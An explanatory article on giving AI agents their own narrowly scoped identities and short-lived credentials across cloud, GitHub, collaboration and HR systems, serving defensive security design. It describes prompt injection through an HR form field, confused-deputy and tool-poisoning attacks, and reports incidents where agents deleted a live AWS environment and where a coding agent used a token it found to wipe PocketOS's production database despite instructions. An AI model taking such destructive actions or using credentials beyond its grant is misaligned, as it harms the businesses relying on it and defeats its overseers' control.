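# Separate, limited accounts for AI agents in cloud, code, collaboration and HR systems

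## What an AI agent logs in with

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and chooses its own steps towards a task. Companies now let agents answer customers, process invoices, write software and set up accounts. Much of this work happens in systems that admit only known users, so to log in, an agent needs an identity the system recognises and a credential, such as a password, key or token.

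The quickest way to give an agent access is to lend it a person's login. According to *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), this has quickly become a common pattern, although security professionals have warned against sharing credentials for as long as passwords have existed. The other way is to give the agent its own identity, with only the permissions it needs for its task. The field is called identity and access management (IAM), and most of its vocabulary is older than language models.

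### The onboarding agent

A hypothetical company hires someone almost every week. An AI agent, called the onboarding agent, now prepares each new hire's accounts, a job an administrator used to do by hand. Before Marta Lopes starts in the payments department, the agent reads her name, start date, department and manager from the HR system. It creates a cloud sandbox where she can try things without affecting live services. It adds her to one team on GitHub, where the company keeps its source code, and invites her to a fixed list of channels and a shared folder in the collaboration suite.

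| System | What the task needs | What else the system holds |
|---|---|---|
| HR system | Read four fields about one new employee | Salaries, bank details, everyone else's records |
| Cloud platform | Open one sandbox | Live services, customer databases |
| GitHub | Add one person to one team | Source code, other teams, organisation settings |
| Collaboration suite | Invite one person to set channels and one folder | Messages, private channels, other folders |

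None of these steps is difficult, but several require an administrator. Ordinary employees at this company cannot open cloud environments or change team membership, because doing so affects what other people can access. The agent therefore needs more permissions than an ordinary employee has. An administrator's login would let it start work immediately, but would also allow much that the job doesn't require, so the onboarding agent is a hard test of narrow permissions.

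*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, sorts agents into risk classes by their capability and the sensitivity of what they work with. Administration, personal data processing and financial operations are in the top class on both measures, and the coalition recommends its full set of controls for them, including short-lived identities and human approval. It considers a narrow account and basic logging enough for a bot that answers public questions.

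### From the model's choice to a changed record

A language model produces text, which can't change anything in GitHub by itself. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines AI agents as hybrid software, part AI model and part ordinary program. An agent acts through tools, which the paper divides into retrieval tools, for collecting information, and execution tools, for making changes. For example, an agent would use a retrieval tool to look up Marta's start date and an execution tool to add her to a team.

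*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) explains that many tools are wrappers around an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a system. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the leading standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through this protocol. A GitHub MCP server, for example, might offer a tool named `add_to_team`.

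The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange. The client, which is the program around the model, requests the list of tools. The server returns each tool's name and description, with a schema of the inputs it accepts. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the client sends the call. Shortened, the call for Marta looks like this:

```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
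  "params": {
    "name": "add_to_team",
    "arguments": { "person": "marta-lopes", "team": "payments" }
  }
}
```

These lines don't show who is calling. The client adds the credential separately. In a sample request from Arcade, a vendor of agent software, an access token sits in a header above the call. The model can therefore choose to add someone to a team without handling the token that authorizes the change. This separation holds only if the agent's builders maintain it. NIST warns that keys and tokens are often left unprotected in configuration files and logs, and an agent that can open those files can read the credentials in them.

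The MCP server then makes its own request to GitHub, with a credential that GitHub accepts. GitHub uses this credential to determine who is acting. If the server holds an administrator's token, GitHub treats Marta's addition as the administrator's act, however carefully the agent identified itself to the server. South noted in 2025 that MCP had not yet fully standardised this step, which often relied on custom solutions.

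The connection between client and server can also be weak, because authorization is optional under the Model Context Protocol (2026). If a server supports authorization and the client connects over the web, both should follow OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving programs limited access. A server that runs on the client's machine and exchanges text directly with the client should take its credentials from the environment, meaning that machine's settings.

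The version of the Model Context Protocol announced in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) removes sessions and sends each request independently, so a server can no longer check a caller once and then rely on the connection. Suppose a tool opens Marta's sandbox and returns the label `sbx_41`, which the model repeats in later calls. Under the protocol, a server that authenticates its callers should check on every call whether the caller may use that sandbox, even if the caller supplies the correct label.

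### Who is calling, and what that identity may do

When a request reaches the cloud platform or GitHub, the system checks which identity sent it (authentication) and whether that identity may take the requested action (authorization).

AWS's *How IAM works* shows the sequence on Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud platform. AWS first matches the credential to a principal, which is any identity, human or software, to which a system can grant permissions. Marta is a principal, and so is the onboarding agent. AWS then gathers the facts for a decision:

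- the action, here opening a sandbox;
- the resource that the action would touch;
- the principal, with its permissions;
- circumstances such as the network address and the time;
- details of the resource, such as its tags.

AWS denies a request by default unless a policy explicitly allows it, and an explicit denial in any policy overrides that permission. The root user, the login created with the AWS account, is generally exempt from the default denial. Permissions can be quite specific. AWS has over 40 separate actions for a user record alone, and a principal that may delete a role still cannot delete a group unless a policy covers groups too.

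GitHub can recognise the onboarding agent and still refuse its request to delete a repository, so a refusal at this stage does not mean that anyone forged a credential. Neither check depends on why the model chose the action, so a sensible request and a foolish one get the same answer if they come from the same principal and are for the same action on the same resource.

Administrators usually grant permissions in groups. A role is a named set of permissions that a principal can hold or take on temporarily. A "sandbox creator" role, for example, might allow its holder to open and list sandboxes. In AWS's *Identity and Access Management*, a role is itself an identity that provides temporary credentials. A scope is a limit written into an access token or app grant, such as "read calendars". The onboarding agent's token for the collaboration suite might have a scope for inviting people but none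 for reading messages.

An MCP server can also list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so the onboarding agent never sees a tool for deleting channels. This keeps the model from trying calls that would fail anyway, but hiding a tool doesn't block calls to it. The Coalition for Secure AI requires a check at every hop and another at the final system, which holds the data.

### Keys, tokens and the accounts behind them

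An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with its requests, such as the key a website uses to fetch maps. It is often the fastest way to get an agent working. NIST objects that an API key does not prove identity, since anyone who has it can call the API, and that it gives broad access that cannot be limited more finely.

An access token is a string, usually short-lived, that a program presents to a system to gain entry. The onboarding agent might receive one for the HR system that expires after an hour. A token can carry scopes, which is an improvement on the key. However, many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A short life limits how long a thief can use one, and some methods tie a token to its rightful holder. Theft remains enough of a problem that NIST (2026) finalized guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse.

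Each key or token belongs to an identity. A service account is created for software, often with a long-lived key or password. For example, a program might use an account called `payroll-export` to send figures to the bank every month. A workload identity belongs to a running piece of software. If the onboarding agent runs on the company's cloud platform, the platform can confirm which program is running and issue it a fresh token, so there is no stored password for anyone to copy.

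These terms overlap. A service account can use short-lived tokens, and some products use that term for what others call a workload identity. Knowing how long an agent's credential lasts and whether anyone else uses the same identity is more useful than knowing which label applies.

### On its own authority, or for a user

According to AWS's *Agent identity and permission management*, an agent works on its own authority when a schedule, an event, an alarm or another agent starts it and no user is involved. When a person makes the request, the agent works on that person's behalf and must stay within that person's permissions.

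The onboarding agent does both. Most of its runs start when the HR system records a new hire, often when nobody is working. In those runs, no user's permissions cap the agent's access, so its own permissions are the only limit. The MCP specification recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but this helps little outside working hours unless the company holds the riskier calls until someone is available to review them.

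Sometimes, though, a manager writes to the agent directly. Suppose Marta's manager asks it for a sandbox for a contractor who has no HR record. The manager isn't allowed to open one, but the agent is. If the agent used its own permissions, the manager would get a sandbox that the cloud platform wouldn't let them open themselves. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its legitimate permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

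The first step in the remedy is to separate two sets of permissions. The Coalition for Secure AI distinguishes an agent's own rights, which belong to its identity, from delegated rights, which it exercises for someone else. Delegation here means that an agent acts for a user while the system can still identify both. As South points out, one agent can alternate between the two ways of working, so whose permissions apply can change from one request to the next and can't be settled permanently at set-up.

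### How much to grant

Least privilege means granting only the permissions a task needs. For the onboarding agent, that means access to four fields in the HR system and no salaries. An identity's reach is everything it can read or change, whether or not it does. If the HR system offers only a key that gives access to every employee's complete record, the agent's reach includes the whole staff's bank details, even if it reads only Marta's four fields.

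Unused access is dangerous because the agent reads some text that the company did not write. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes it follow someone else's instructions. Kim and colleagues call the attack direct when the attacker's words enter through the user's own input, and indirect when they are in material that the agent retrieves. For example, a newcomer could fill in the name field of an HR form with a sentence telling the onboarding agent to add them to the administrators' team. If the model obeys, its request reaches GitHub with a genuine credential and passes authentication. Authorization can still stop the request if the agent's identity has no power over that team.

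An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Agents work from broad instructions and may try several ways to reach a goal. NIST warns that an agent with wide access may use unexpected tools or data and delete whole datasets. It adds that even a tightly limited agent may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more permissions. A company that limits an agent's own permissions therefore also has to remove any credentials the agent could reach.

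A developer can read conventional software's code and list the permissions it requires, but an agent chooses its steps as it runs. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict an agent's actions. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's notice for a conference session on what NIST learned from them and its planned demonstration project.

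The onboarding agent's permissions are easy to set because the company can write them down before the first run. The agent may vary the order of its steps or retry a failed call in an unforeseen way, but the company already knows which four fields, which kind of sandbox, and which team, channels and folder the job involves. It can't make such a list for a general office assistant, which takes whatever request comes in.

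## What goes wrong when an agent uses an administrator's account

The company could skip the list of permissions and give the onboarding agent the login of Jonas Weber, the administrator who used to prepare accounts by hand. His account already works in all four systems, so the agent could start the same day. The account can also delete customer databases, remove people from GitHub and open any employee's HR record, a risk the company accepted when only Jonas used it.

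### Permissions that assume a person's judgment

Administrators have broad permissions because nobody can foresee every problem they will have to fix, and because their employer trusts them to judge when to use each permission. Jonas, for example, has permission to delete a database, but he recognises the one that holds live orders and would check with someone before touching it, even though no setting in the cloud platform requires him to.

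An agent that uses an administrator's account has the administrator's permissions but not their judgment. The AWS blog post *Secure AI agent access patterns to AWS resources using Model Context Protocol* gives examples of mistakes that can follow, even without an attacker. An agent assigned to clear temporary files might mistake production data (the data of live systems) for temporary files. An agent trying to reduce storage costs might wrongly conclude that files in constant use are unused and delete them.

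The first security principle in the AWS post is "Assume all granted permissions could be used". If an agent has permission to delete stored files and a tool that can send delete requests, the company must assume the agent can delete any file the permission covers. Reviewing the agent's code can't rule this out, since the model chooses its steps as it runs.

AWS recommends that companies consider both what an agent needs to do and how much damage it could cause if it acted outside its purpose, then limit its permissions so that the possible damage is no more than they could accept. An agent may still have permission to delete things, as the clean-up agent does, but only in the folder that holds temporary files.

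If the onboarding agent uses Jonas's account, the worst outcome includes the loss of every customer database. With an identity limited to its task, the agent could still do real harm, but the business would survive it. The agent could open unwanted sandboxes, leak four fields about a new employee, or add the wrong person to the payments team, where they could read the team's source code.

### Thousands of calls before anyone looks

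According to AWS, an agent can make thousands of API calls in seconds. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by six cyber security agencies from five countries, warns that agents can act faster than people can monitor them, letting malicious behaviour and errors go unnoticed.

Suppose a faulty import in the HR system marks 400 existing employees as new hires. The agent finds that they already have accounts and deletes the old ones so it can create new ones. An administrator working by hand would probably stop at the second or third familiar name, but the agent could delete all 400 accounts before anyone opened the first alert. If the agent's account had no permission to delete other accounts, the system would refuse all 400 requests, and the mistake would leave only a confusing log.

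The agencies also recommend limiting how fast an agent can send requests. That would help with the 400 accounts, but a single request can delete a database.

### Injected text gets the whole account

If the agent uses Jonas's administrator account, authorization checks won't stop a new hire who hides instructions in the name field of an HR form. If the instructions are to add someone to the administrators' team on GitHub and the model follows them, GitHub will make the change because the request comes from an administrator's account. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password. The same attack could work on any other system where Jonas has an account and the agent has a tool to access it.

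The attacker may also be someone who is allowed to talk to the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs software patches and has broad write access to the company's devices. A malicious insider who isn't in the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and delete the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. This is known as the confused deputy problem, and an attacker can gain more from it when the agent has broader permissions.

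AWS describes "tool poisoning", in which an attacker alters an MCP server or code it relies on. The altered tool then uses the agent's credentials to copy sensitive data to the attacker. A better model would not prevent this, because the fault is in the tool, but narrower credentials would limit what the tool could copy.

### Approvals, logs and the off switch

Many companies require one person to request a risky change and another to approve it. An agent with an administrator's account may be able to give the approval itself, since the system accepts approvals from that account. If administrators are exempt from the rule, the agent is too. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions need human approval.

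The logs also become misleading. If the agent deletes a shared folder, the deletion appears under Jonas's name because the agent used his administrator account. The agencies warn that harmful actions under a trusted identity can look legitimate in the logs, which can delay detection.

Shutting the agent down is also harder. If it logs in with Jonas's password, the company can stop it by suspending his account, but this locks out the person best placed to repair the damage. Changing the password is less drastic, but any session or token the agent already holds may keep working for a while. When Jonas leaves the company, closing his account also stops the agent from setting up accounts for new employees, so the company may be tempted to keep a former employee's administrator account open. If the agent has its own account, the company can remove either one's access without affecting the other's.

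### The AWS Cost Explorer interruption

In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, broke down in one region in mainland China. Amazon and some of its staff gave different explanations.

The Financial Times published the staff's account in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the AWS interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, to make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes would normally require.

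Amazon blamed a misconfigured role. It said the same problem could have been caused by any developer tool, with or without AI, or by a person working by hand. It called the event extremely limited and said no customer had enquired about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorization by default before it acts. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. The Stack noted that the company did not specify who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers access by an agent.

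Employees also told the Financial Times about a second incident, which involved Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two versions of the December event largely agree about permissions. In both, an engineer's role allowed the deletion of a live environment, an AI tool was working with that role's permissions, and review by a second person was added as a safeguard only afterwards. The remaining dispute is whether the tool's choice was partly to blame.

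Amazon is right that AWS would have accepted the same deletion from a person, which is a reason to narrow the role, whoever uses it. But the agent may still have added risk, because a person with the same excess permissions might never have thought of deleting the environment. If Kiro had used its own role without permission to delete environments, AWS would have rejected the request, whichever explanation is correct. Someone could misconfigure that role too, but a reviewer would find the error more easily because they would compare the role with one task instead of an engineer's entire job.

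### The PocketOS deletion

An agent can also gain an administrator's power without being given an administrator's account. PocketOS, a small company, makes booking and payment software for car rental firms. An AI agent deleted its database, which it kept with the hosting company Railway, on 24 April 2026, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

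In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes how the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a mismatched credential during a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing. The agent chose to fix this by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a storage area. It looked for an API token to do this and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent sent one request with it, and Railway deleted the production database in nine seconds.

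The backups that Railway kept in the same volume also seemed to be gone, and PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers at the counter but no record of their bookings. Crane used payment histories, calendars and emails to rebuild the missing records. Railway later recovered the data.

The agent used a borrowed token, not an administrator's login, and nobody at PocketOS had chosen to let it do so. When critics suggested that the company had allowed the agent too much access, Crane replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," Information Age reported. But this made little difference once the agent had the token, because the token covered the whole Railway account and Railway treated the request as valid.

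NIST's warning about forgotten credentials applies here, because a separate, limited identity for the agent would not have been enough while the stronger token was on the disk. PocketOS also needed to keep that token where the agent could not find it, or use a token that could only manage domains.

The agent's written instructions did not prevent the deletion either. They prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for them, and when Crane questioned the agent afterwards, it listed the rules it had broken. Crane concluded that such instructions are only advisory and that the API and its tokens have to enforce the limits.

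#### Could PocketOS have used a narrower token?

Crane complained that Railway's tokens were not limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning all-powerful. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, saying that narrower tokens existed but PocketOS's token had the widest access available. He conceded that the token-creation screen did not make the right choice obvious, and that the easiest route gave a token more access than the work required.

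The documentation supports Railway on environments. Railway's *Public API Reference* already described tokens for a single environment in January 2026, three months before the deletion. By December, Railway's *Public API* listed four kinds of credential:

| Credential | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything its owner may do, in all their workspaces |
| Workspace token | All resources in one workspace |
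| Project token | One environment in one project |
| OAuth access token | Whatever a user has granted to an outside app |

Crane had a point about operations. The documentation says the first three kinds of token are limited by where they can act, and it describes no way to restrict them to one kind of action, such as managing domains. A token for the staging environment could not have reached production. But if the domains belonged to live services, PocketOS would have needed a production token, which might still have been able to delete the database there.

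Only Railway's OAuth route also limits the level of access. An outside app can request viewer, member or admin rights, the user picks which workspaces or projects it can access, and the access token expires after an hour. Viewer rights would suit an agent that only reads, but no level covers only domains.

After the incident, Railway's *Changelog #0288* announced that customers could undo volume deletions made through the API for 48 hours, as they already could on the company's dashboard. Abdelwahab adds that Railway also delays the deletion of backups and will reconsider how it presents the choice of tokens. Delaying deletion helps protect against an agent's mistakes even when its permissions are too broad, but it can't retrieve data that the agent has copied or sent to someone else.

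### When reusing a person's account makes sense

Reusing a human account lets a developer try an idea in an afternoon without requesting new accounts in four systems. If the trial uses invented data in an isolated environment, setting up a separate account may take more effort than the risk justifies. The danger is that a successful trial goes into daily use with the same login.

Another argument for letting an agent use a person's account is that the company has already reviewed that person's permissions, while it would have to set up and check a new identity. This has some force for an ordinary employee with modest access. It is weak for an administrator, because the company reviewed whether it could trust Jonas with those permissions and didn't consider what would happen if software used them thousands of times without him.

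The most practical argument for a limited account concerns products that don't offer narrow permissions. In the Railway forum thread *API Token Read Only Access*, mariocodesforfun asked whether the API had a read-only option. The reply was that a token should inherit its user's access, so a customer could invite a user with a lesser role, such as "deployer". Another customer later asked for read-only tokens to have more peace of mind when working with AI agents.

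That answer is also a reason to create a separate account. A product that can't limit a token's permissions may still be able to limit those of the user behind it, and the company can create that user for the agent alone. If the product has only one level of access, a separate account doesn't limit what the agent can read or change, but it still gives the company a clear log and an off switch. The company can also put a small program between the agent and the product that holds the powerful credential and offers the agent only the one operation it needs. This works only if the agent can't read the program's credential.

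Some products can make a shared account safer. Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026) describes a permission ceiling, a rule that caps what an identity can do whatever else it is granted. In Snowflake, a platform for storing and analysing data, this ceiling applies only while an agent is acting for a user. The agent can do only what both the user's roles and the ceiling allow:

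- If Jonas may read and delete a table, and the ceiling allows only reading, the agent can read the table and Jonas can still delete it.
- If the ceiling allows reading but Jonas has no access to the table, the agent can't read it either.

This makes excess permissions much less dangerous while the agent works through Snowflake's own controls, but it doesn't help with the company's other systems.

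### A coding assistant with its developer watching

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, the limit on tasks would rule out the onboarding agent, which handles personal data, whichever account it used. It would also rule out much of what companies already do with agents. A flat ban on agents using people's accounts would similarly rule out some existing uses of coding assistants.

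A coding assistant typically runs on a developer's own machine, under the developer's account. It edits the files the developer is working on and runs commands to test them. A separate account would need access to most of the same files. The developer can watch each step, and colleagues can review the code before it goes live. In this setting, banning agents from using a person's account seems to add a lot of work for little safety.

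Much depends on how closely the developer watches. Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, according to the company's August 2026 post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Hyrax reports that when Anthropic tested people with dangerous commands, they caught only 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

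Anthropic cites such results in favour of its auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. That is a large improvement, but it still let through 116 dangerous commands, any of which could have reached production with an administrator's account.

The assistant may also find more on the machine than the developer expected. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. The assistant instead read all the variables on the computer, where programs often keep credentials, and exposed live passwords. In the PocketOS case, the harm also came from a credential that the coding assistant happened to be able to access, not from the developer's ordinary right to edit code.

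An AI agent should never use an administrator's account, but a supervised assistant can reasonably work under a developer's ordinary account if that account can't change production and the machine holds no credentials that can. Developers who are also administrators need a second, ordinary account for this work. For cloud access, AWS recommends giving the assistant a role made for agents, with narrower permissions than the developer's. The limits have to be in the role itself, because AWS doesn't mark a command as agent traffic when the assistant bypasses the MCP server.

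A sandbox on the developer's machine adds protection by keeping the assistant's tools away from the rest of the computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. A developer who finds that too much trouble can at least move production credentials off the machine.

The onboarding agent doesn't qualify for this exception because most of its runs start with nobody watching, and its job is to change other people's access in live systems.

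## How an agent proves its identity without a stored password

A narrow identity limits what the onboarding agent can do, but not who can log in as the agent. Suppose the company creates a service account for the agent and saves the account's key in a file next to the agent's code. Anyone who copies that file can log in as the agent from any computer, and the key works until someone revokes it. The PocketOS token had the same weakness.

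Keys also get copied between systems. To let an automated GitHub job reach its cloud platform, a company has traditionally created a key on the platform and duplicated it in GitHub, as GitHub's *OpenID Connect* explains. Each copy can end up in a backup or a log, and whoever replaces the key has to find every place that uses it.

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys, while only 21.9% treat agents as principals in their own right. Moving the key into an encrypted store doesn't by itself remove the need for a stored secret, because the agent then needs a password for the store. The agent's first proof of identity therefore has to be something other than a stored secret.

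### Checking which software is running

In attestation, a platform determines which software is requesting an identity, and where it is running, from facts that the software can't simply make up. A cloud platform already has many of these facts because it started the machine.

SPIRE is a program that performs attestation on several platforms. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a check of the machine followed by a check of the program. For the onboarding agent, it would go like this:

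1. An administrator registers the agent with a central SPIRE server and lists the properties a program must have to receive the agent's identity, such as the operating system account it runs under.
2. A SPIRE helper on the machine proves which machine it is on. On AWS, it sends the server a document that AWS issues to each virtual machine, and the server checks the document with AWS.
3. The onboarding agent starts and asks the helper for its identity, without sending a password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling and looks up that process's properties.
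4. If the properties match the registration, the helper gives the agent an identity document.

Another program on the same machine can make the same request, but it can't get the agent's document unless its properties match the ones the administrator registered for the agent. If the administrator registered only an operating system account that five programs share, all five match. A fingerprint of the agent's packaged code, which Otsuka and colleagues include among the properties SPIRE can check, would distinguish the agent from the other four.

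### SPIFFE names and identity documents

SPIRE implements SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard for naming and identifying software. A SPIFFE identifier looks like a web address, so the onboarding agent's might be `spiffe://company.example/hr/onboarding-agent`. Here `company.example` is the trust domain, meaning the organisation or environment whose keys sign the identity documents, and `/hr/onboarding-agent` names the workload. SPIFFE recommends separate trust domains for testing and production, which lets a production system reject a document from the less protected test environment.

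The identifier is a name and need not be secret. The agent proves its identity with the signed document, which comes in two formats. One is a certificate, which ties the name to a public key. The agent signs data with the matching private key, and anyone with the certificate can check the signature, so the agent proves who it is without sending the private key. The other format is a JSON Web Token (JWT), a signed text that lists facts about its holder. SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a JWT can present it as their own. SPIRE replaces both kinds frequently and automatically.

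An agent exchanges its identity document for an access token to one service, and that service controls what the agent may do. The document itself grants no permissions. For example, HashiCorp Vault, which stores passwords and keys, has accepted SPIFFE documents directly since version 1.21, so an agent can retrieve what it needs from Vault without a password. Otsuka and colleagues report that the payments company Block runs SPIFFE in production together with OAuth and a related standard.

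### A GitHub job that takes on an AWS role

Attestation works on a platform that can inspect the software. In workload identity federation, a second platform accepts identity documents from the first, so software running on the first can use services on the second.

GitHub Actions runs automated jobs on GitHub. Suppose the company keeps a welcome page for new employees in a GitHub repository, and a job copies the page to AWS storage whenever someone edits it. The job runs on a machine that AWS can't inspect, but GitHub knows which repository the job came from and can put this in a signed token. The exchange uses OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for such tokens:

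1. An administrator registers GitHub in AWS as an identity provider and creates a role that can write to the welcome page's storage. The role's trust policy states which jobs may take it on.
2. When the job starts, it requests a token from GitHub. The job's settings must include `id-token: write`, which, despite its name, only lets the job request the token.
3. The job sends the token to AWS. According to AWS's *AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity*, this request needs no AWS credential.
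4. AWS validates the token and compares its contents with the trust policy.
5. If they match, AWS returns temporary credentials for the role, and the job uses them to copy the page.

GitHub's sample token expires after five minutes. The AWS credentials last an hour by default, but a job can request any duration from 15 minutes to the role's maximum, which an administrator can set as high as 12 hours. They expire at a set time even if the job ends sooner, although GitHub describes them as valid only for a single job. With the default, a stolen copy could still work for 58 minutes after a two-minute job, so a short job should request 15 minutes.

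The trust policy does most of the work here. Shortened, its condition might look like this:

```json
"StringEquals": {
  "sub": "repo:example-co@1234/welcome-page@5678:ref:refs/heads/main"
}
```

The job must come from the `welcome-page` repository and run on its main branch, where the company keeps reviewed code. GitHub also shows a looser version that has a wildcard after the repository name and accepts jobs from any branch. With that version, anyone who can add a branch could write a job that takes on the role before a colleague has reviewed it.

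GitHub (2026) added the permanent ID numbers after each `@` because tokens previously identified a repository only by name. If a company gave up its GitHub name and a stranger registered it, the stranger's jobs could produce tokens with the same contents, and AWS would accept them wherever the old trust policy remained. The ID numbers became automatic for repositories created after 15 July 2026. Existing repositories keep the old format unless their owners opt in, rename them or transfer them.

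### Google Cloud's Agent Identity

Google Cloud combines these steps for AI agents in a feature called Agent Identity. In 2026, Hemrajani announced its general release for Agent Runtime, Google's service for hosting agents, in *What's new in IAM*.

If the company hosts the onboarding agent there and deploys it with this feature, Google Cloud assigns the agent a SPIFFE identifier that includes the organisation, project, region and agent ID. It also installs a certificate that is valid for 24 hours and renews it automatically. To open a sandbox, the agent requests an access token, which Google Cloud ties to that certificate. Administrators grant permissions directly to the agent's identifier.

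An agent identity differs from a Google Cloud service account in three ways. Several programs can share a service account, while an agent identity belongs to one deployed agent by default. Developers can download a long-lived key for a service account, but Agent Identity doesn't offer one, so there is no key to leave in a file. Administrators can also let other principals impersonate a service account, meaning obtain credentials and act in its name. Nobody can impersonate an agent identity, so the company doesn't have to work out who else might be behind the onboarding agent's requests.

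A developer has to opt in to the feature by setting `identity_type=AGENT_IDENTITY`, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. Agents deployed without this setting run under a service account or a similar Google-managed account. The `effectiveIdentity` field shows which identity an agent has. The company deploying the agent can also create the identity before uploading any code, so an administrator can set the permissions before the agent first runs.

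If the company deletes the agent and deploys a replacement, the new agent gets a new identifier, even if it has the same name and code. An administrator then has to grant its permissions again, but the new identifier prevents the problem GitHub had with recycled names.

### Tying a token to its holder

If someone copies the onboarding agent's Google Cloud token and tries it on a laptop, Google Cloud rejects the request with a 401 error because of mutual TLS, whereas an ordinary bearer token would have worked.

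TLS is the encryption behind secure web connections. Normally only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS the caller presents one too, and signs part of the opening exchange with its private key to prove that the certificate is its own. *RFC 8705*, an internet standard, uses this to protect tokens. The issuer puts a fingerprint of the caller's certificate in the token, and the receiving service compares it with the certificate on the connection. A thief who finds the token in a log can't open a matching connection without the private key.

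A mutual TLS connection ends at the first system that decrypts it. If that system is a gateway, the service behind it can't see the agent's certificate. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) avoids this by putting the proof in the request. *RFC 9449* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues) requires a fresh signature for every request. The signature covers the type of request, the address, the time, a unique number and a fingerprint of the token. The service checks the signature against the public key that the issuer tied to the token.

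With DPoP, a thief who copies a whole request gets a signature that works only for that type of request to that address, and only for a short time. The standard signature doesn't cover the body of the request, which might name the person to add to a team, so DPoP still needs TLS to stop anyone from altering the body.

Google Cloud uses mutual TLS when an agent calls Google's own services directly, and adds DPoP when the agent works through Agent Gateway, a checkpoint for agents' traffic. Developers can switch the protection off so that agents can share tokens, but Google strongly discourages this.

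Neither method helps if the attacker's code runs inside the agent's own software, where it can use the private key. Fett and colleagues say that DPoP itself most likely has no feasible defence against this. They were discussing malicious scripts in web browsers, but a poisoned tool running in the same process as the onboarding agent could also use the key.

### Services that accept only a key

The onboarding agent's HR system may accept only an API key. Someone then has to store a long-lived secret, preferably in a credential vault rather than a file. The vault encrypts the key and releases it only to callers that prove an approved identity, and the onboarding agent can prove its identity with its certificate.

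Google calls its vault the Agent Identity auth manager, and Hemrajani announced it as a preview. According to Google Cloud's *Authenticate using API key with auth manager*, an administrator creates an entry for the outside service and gives the agent's identity permission to use it. When the model picks the HR tool, the software around the model pauses the call, fetches the key from the vault and adds it to the request.

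The vault still returns the key to the agent's software, where malicious code could copy it. The HR system would then accept the key from anyone, because an ordinary API key has no certificate or signature tied to it.

To keep a secret from an agent, another system must add it to the request. Otsuka and colleagues describe vaults that give the agent a handle, a reference that is useless elsewhere. The agent presents the handle, and the vault either calls the outside service itself or returns a short-lived token for that one call. Google Cloud can also keep a credential from the agent if the company uses Agent Gateway with Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace AI product. Google's vault encrypts the credential, and only the gateway decrypts it. However, Google promises this for end users' credentials, so the protection may not cover an API key that the onboarding agent uses on its own authority.

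AWS's *Manage credential providers with AgentCore Identity* says that agents never have direct access to long-term secrets or refresh tokens (longer-lived tokens that programs exchange for new access tokens). This is easiest with OAuth, because the vault can keep the refresh token and give the agent an access token that soon expires. An API key has no short-lived substitute, so whichever program sends the request must have the key. If the HR vendor offers both methods, the company should choose OAuth.

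### A one-hour token and a 90-day key

Many companies replace, or rotate, their long-lived keys on a schedule. The table compares a bearer token that lasts an hour with a key that the company rotates every 90 days, assuming a thief copies the credential at a random moment and nobody notices.

| | One-hour token | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|
| Longest time a stolen copy works | 1 hour | 2,160 hours |
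| Average time a stolen copy works | 30 minutes | 45 days |
| Chance that a copy still works a day later | None | About 99% |
| Stops a thief who acts within seconds | No | No |

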